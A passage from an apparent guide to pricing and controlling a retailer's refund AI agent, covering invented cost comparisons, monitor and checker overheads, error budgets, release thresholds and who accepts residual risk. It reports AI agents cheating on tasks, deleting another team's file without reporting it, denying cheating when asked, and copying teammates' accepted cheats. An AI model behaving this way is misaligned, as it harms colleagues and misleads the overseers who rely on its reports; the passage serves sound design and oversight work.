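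Lee and colleagues conclude that capability and control are in tension. The interviews show that developers experience this tension, but nobody measured how much usefulness the products lost or how far the risks fell. Some controls, such as making actions reversible, don't make the product less useful. The same is true of the retailer's idempotency key, which stops the agent from paying twice.

The sample comes from a single company that has its own AI ethics board and includes only people who had already worked on these risks. Developers elsewhere may well do less about them.

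### Three designs for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer saves £6 for each of its 10,000 daily requests that staff don't have to handle. It is considering three designs:

- **A bounded agent** handles 8,000 requests at a running cost of 20p each and gets 1% wrong.
- **The same agent with reviews** also has staff check 1,600 of its decisions at £2 each, which cuts the errors from 80 to 24.
- **An open-ended agent** handles 9,500 requests at 50p each and gets 2% wrong.

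The daily net value is the saving minus the cost of running the agent, the reviews and the errors. All these figures are invented.

| Design | Value before errors | Errors | Net value at £80 per error | Net value at £20 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded agent | £46,400 | 80 | £40,000 | £44,800 |
| Bounded agent with reviews | £43,200 | 24 | **£41,280** | £42,720 |
| Open-ended agent | £52,250 | 190 | £37,050 | **£48,450** |

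At £80 per error, the reviewed agent is the best of the three and the open-ended agent is the worst. At £20, the order reverses. Before the cost of errors is counted, the open-ended agent is £5,850 ahead of the bounded one because it handles more requests. But it makes 110 more errors, so it loses that lead once an error costs about £53. The reviews cost £3,200 and prevent 56 errors, so they pay for themselves only when an error costs more than about £57. Between £53 and £57, the bounded agent without reviews is best. At £55, all three designs are within £200 of each other, so the retailer can choose on other grounds.

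So the result depends heavily on what an error costs, which is hard to estimate. Wrongly paying a refund on a £40 kettle costs the retailer £40. Wrongly refusing one might save it £40 if the customer gives up, or lose it hundreds of pounds in future sales if she shops elsewhere. The customer loses £40 either way, so a retailer that counts only its own losses will underestimate the cost of refusing valid claims.

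The reviews also need testing before anyone pays for them. In the earlier example, 1,600 two-minute reviews caught 34 wrong refunds. A £2 review lasts eight minutes at £15 an hour, so reviewers should catch more, but they would probably also need better alerts to catch 56. If they still caught only 34, the design with reviews would be worth about £39,500 at £80 per error, slightly less than the agent without reviews.

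### A rare loss that could close the company

Suppose the open-ended agent can search all customer records, and that once in 10,000 days it sends the whole database to a stranger, which costs the retailer £20 million. That averages £2,000 a day. At £20 per error, the open-ended agent's average value falls to £46,450, which is still £1,650 more than the bounded agent's.

But if the retailer can't survive a loss of more than £10 million, this design gives it a 3.6% chance of going bankrupt each year, or about one in six over five years. In the average, that risk counts the same as losing £2,000 every day, which the retailer could easily afford. Bankruptcy would also end the retailer's chance to benefit from the higher average.

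The probability is a guess too. To be 95% confident that the leak happens less than once in 10,000 days, the retailer would have to run the agent for about 30,000 days (82 years) without a leak. If the true rate were once in 2,000 days, the average would drop to £38,450 and the open-ended agent would be the worst of the three designs.

Restricting permissions avoids much of this guesswork because it limits the size of the loss. The bounded agent can read only the order it is working on, so a similar mistake would expose one customer's address.

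Public complaints about AI agents suggest that harm is spread unevenly across incidents. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents reported by users. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If a minor incident cost £10, a significant one £100 and a severe one £10,000, the severe incidents would account for 94% of the total cost. These costs are invented and the reports are unverified. People also rarely post about an agent that worked, so the collection can't show how often agents fail.

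A company can first reject any design that is too likely to cause a loss it wouldn't survive, and then compare the average results of the rest. Rejecting every design that might cause such a loss would rule out almost everything, since someone can imagine a ruinous failure for any system that handles money, so the company has to decide how unlikely the loss must be before it accepts the risk.

### What controls cost when researchers measured them

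Data on how much enforcement slows agents down is patchy. According to the August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, five of the six enforcement systems it compared had no figures for the delay they added, and none of the studies it covered reported the effect on total task time.

Other papers fill some of the gap. *AgentBouncer* (2026) has a language model judge a coding agent's critical system calls, and compares this with other defences, including AgentSentinel and AgentSpec. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives a coding agent extra checks learned from its past failures. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a model to inspect every tool call, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses one to check an airline agent's changes to records. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) adds agents that plan and verify.

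| Control | Added cost | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentBouncer* | 38% | 79% (from 60 to 108 seconds) |
| AgentSentinel, which called a model about 64 times per task | 364% | 356% |
| AgentSpec, which uses rules in ordinary code | None | Minimal |
| *AgentGuard* | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| *StepGuard* | About 825 extra tokens per task | 2.5 seconds, or 7% of total task time |
| *PolicyGuard* | 7% to 21%, depending on the model | Mainly on tasks that change records |
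| *The Verifier Tax* | 2.0 to 2.8 times the tokens | 1.6 to 2.2 times the model calls |

Much of the difference comes from the number of extra model calls. Checks in ordinary code add almost no delay. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), they took less than half a millisecond per call, though with a mock model. A smaller model can also make a check faster. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) describes a check that averages 3.6 model calls but took only 2.9 seconds per case on a small, fast model.

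Percentages can make a cheap control look expensive: the 38% in the first row is $0.0036 per task, or $36 for 10,000 tasks. If a policy-checking model added 21% to the bounded agent's 20p, the retailer would pay about £340 more a day. At £80 per error, the check would pay for itself by preventing five errors a day, while the human reviews have to prevent 40. The delay may matter more than the money, since a customer in a live chat will notice an extra 48 seconds, though one waiting for an email won't.

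Averages hide expensive runs here too. When a checker blocks an action, the agent tries again with a longer text, and the checker may block that as well. *The Verifier Tax* reports that one run in 20 with one small model used at least 355,000 tokens. A spending limit on each request would stop such a run, but staff would then have to finish the case.

Controls can also change how often the agent succeeds. On the tasks described earlier, rules in code and extra agents each raised success in some cases and lowered it in others. *AgentGuard* cut abnormal runs by 61.4% across 100 coding tasks while preserving normal behaviour, but its checks are specific to each code repository, so another team would have to learn its own checks.

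Repeated runs are simpler to price because each costs about as much as the first. *ChannelGuard* (2026) runs its verifier five times on each piece of work, and estimates that using three runs instead would save about 40% of the total time. The retailer could run the bounded agent three times on each request, before any money moves, and take the majority decision. The two extra runs would cost £3,200 a day, the same as the 1,600 reviews. If the agent's errors were random, they would fall from 80 to about 2. But if half of them came from requests that the agent always misreads, about 41 would remain, compared with 24 after the reviews.

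Running the agent twice and sending only the disagreements to staff would be cheaper. On the same assumption, the second run would cost £1,600 and produce about 80 disagreements, which staff could settle for £160. If staff settled them correctly, this would prevent about 40 errors at £44 each, compared with £57 each for the reviews.

### Choosing a different model

The choice of model can change the risk as much as the controls around it. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a large file that another team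 was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the architect has to choose a particular version and can't rely on the developer's name. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The ranking also depends on the type of risk. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, which may matter more to a retailer whose agent reads strangers' messages all day.

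The retailer can't multiply these rates by its own traffic, because the scenarios probably leave more room for cheating than most refund requests do. But an agent told to close cases only when there is a photograph on file might attach one from the product catalogue. The retailer could include a few situations like this in its own tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

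A test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July found smaller differences between models. The institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks and counted attempts to break the rules, such as looking up published answers. 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report, that the rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

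A model's rate of cheating can also change when it works alongside other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When they saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. The architect should therefore block rejected work and also keep it out of any memory that other agents read.

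A cheaper model saves money only if it makes few additional mistakes. Halving the bounded agent's running cost to 10p would save £800 a day. At £80 per error, ten more errors a day would cancel that saving, so the retailer would lose money by switching if the error rate rose from 1% to above 1.125%.

### Spending an error budget

The model, the customers and the tricks they try will all change after launch, so a level of autonomy that was right in March may be wrong in June. The CASE framework's link between autonomy and recent errors, mentioned earlier, is meant to deal with this. Telukunta and colleagues call the agent's allowance of mistakes an error budget and define it as:

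*B* = (1 − target) × number of decisions

The 99.5% target allows 40 errors a day, as noted earlier, or 1,200 over 30 days. Errors include actions based on invented facts, actions outside the agent's job, policy breaches and overspending. At 80 errors a day, the bounded agent would use up this allowance on day 15. With reviews, it would make 24 errors a day, or 720 over the 30 days.

The framework then makes autonomy a function of the remaining budget, *a* = *g*(*B*remaining). The function *g* can take any form as long as more remaining budget never means less autonomy. The company has to choose the actual steps, which might look like this:

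| Budget used so far | Refunds the agent can pay alone |
|---|---|
| Well below the share of the month that has passed | Up to £100, with a trial of £120 on 1% of requests |
| About level with it | Up to £100 |
| Well above it | Up to £50 |
| All of it | None, and simple refunds go through the fixed workflow |

This version compares the remaining budget with the time left because an agent exactly on target would have only a tenth of its budget left on day 27. A rule based on the remaining budget alone would restrict that agent even though it was meeting its target.

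Telukunta and colleagues contrast this approach with autonomy "granted by approval memo". The approach is clearly better than a decision that nobody revisits, but they don't report any test of whether it reduces harm, and it has several practical problems.

Some errors are discovered late. The undamaged kettle came back to the warehouse after two weeks, so a fraud could spread for that long before it showed up in the budget. Random checks find errors sooner, but the results are noisy. If staff checked 100 refunds a day, an agent that was exactly on target would show no errors on about 61% of days. Over 30 days they would expect to find 15 errors, but anything from 8 to 23 would be within normal variation. The retailer should therefore adjust the agent's autonomy monthly and rely on alerts to catch sudden problems.

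Counting errors also gives a wrong £4,000 refund the same weight as a wrong £40 one. Setting the error budget in pounds would fix that. Finally, a team that wants its agent to have more freedom has a reason not to look hard for mistakes, so someone outside the team should count them.

### Setting a release threshold

Before launch the retailer has no budget to consult, so it needs a standard that the agent must meet in tests. One of the IBM developers set a minimum score of 80% for an IT agent, because below that it was "actively harming your system". The bounded refund agent saves £5.80 per case after running costs and each error costs £80, so it loses money only if it gets more than 7.25% of cases wrong. At a 7% error rate it would still save money, but it would give 560 people a day the wrong decision. The threshold should therefore also reflect how the retailer is willing to treat its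 customers.

Suppose the retailer sets the maximum error rate at 0.5%. If an agent handled 598 test requests without an error, the retailer could be 95% confident that it met the limit. But an acceptable agent, with a true error rate of 0.3%, would fail that test five times out of six. A longer test that allows some errors is fairer. If the retailer ran 10,000 different requests and allowed 37 errors, the 0.3% agent would pass about nine times in ten, and an agent at 0.5% would pass less than one time in 20. The runs would cost £2,000. Having staff work out the right answers at £2 each would cost another £20,000, though the retailer could reuse the answers to test later versions of the agent.

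The error rate shouldn't be able to make up for a failure elsewhere. In the release process that Telukunta and colleagues describe, software blocks an agent until its monitoring is complete, its connections to other agents are on record, and its tools have only the permissions they need. For the refund agent, the retailer might require:

- No more than 37 errors in 10,000 requests.
- No refund above what the customer paid, even when the test messages are hostile.
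- No second payment when the team shuts down the server in the middle of a refund.
- A stop control that halts all payments within five minutes, which would limit further losses to about £3,500 at the usual rate of requests.

The retailer should set these numbers before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, if the agent makes 41 errors in the week before Christmas, someone will argue for a limit of 45 so that the agent passes.

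### Who can accept the remaining risk

Even the reviewed design would make 24 errors a day. At £80 each, they would cost about £700,000 a year, and someone has to decide that this is acceptable.

The architect can estimate the risk but should not be the one to accept it, because the losses come out of other people's budgets. That decision should go to someone who controls the money at stake and can stop the agent. At the retailer, the head of customer service could accept the £700,000 if her budget covers it. The board would have to decide about the database leak, since a leak could close the company. Nobody at the retailer can accept a loss on behalf of a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, so that customer needs an easy way to reach a person who can correct the refusal.

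At IBM, 15 of the 35 developers described risks they didn't fully own, because another team had built the component or the risk seemed to fall outside their job. One said that when an agent's behaviour can't be reproduced, "it's basically the organization's responsibility". Another said, "there's no one ready to take the responsibility". If everyone in a company thinks this way, the company can launch an agent without anyone accepting the risk.

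Someone still has to make this decision when there is an error budget. Whoever sets the target at 99.5% accepts up to 1,200 errors a month, and should know that number before signing. They also need to know which estimates, such as one leak in 10,000 days, are guesses rather than measurements.

The acceptance of risk should have an end date, and a new model or an additional tool should prompt an earlier review. Telukunta and colleagues also recommend sending the most serious alerts straight to the accountable executive, because managers tend to soften bad news as they pass it up. If the head of customer service accepted losses of £700,000 a year and the agent loses £200,000 in its first month, she should hear about it that month, while she can still change her mind.
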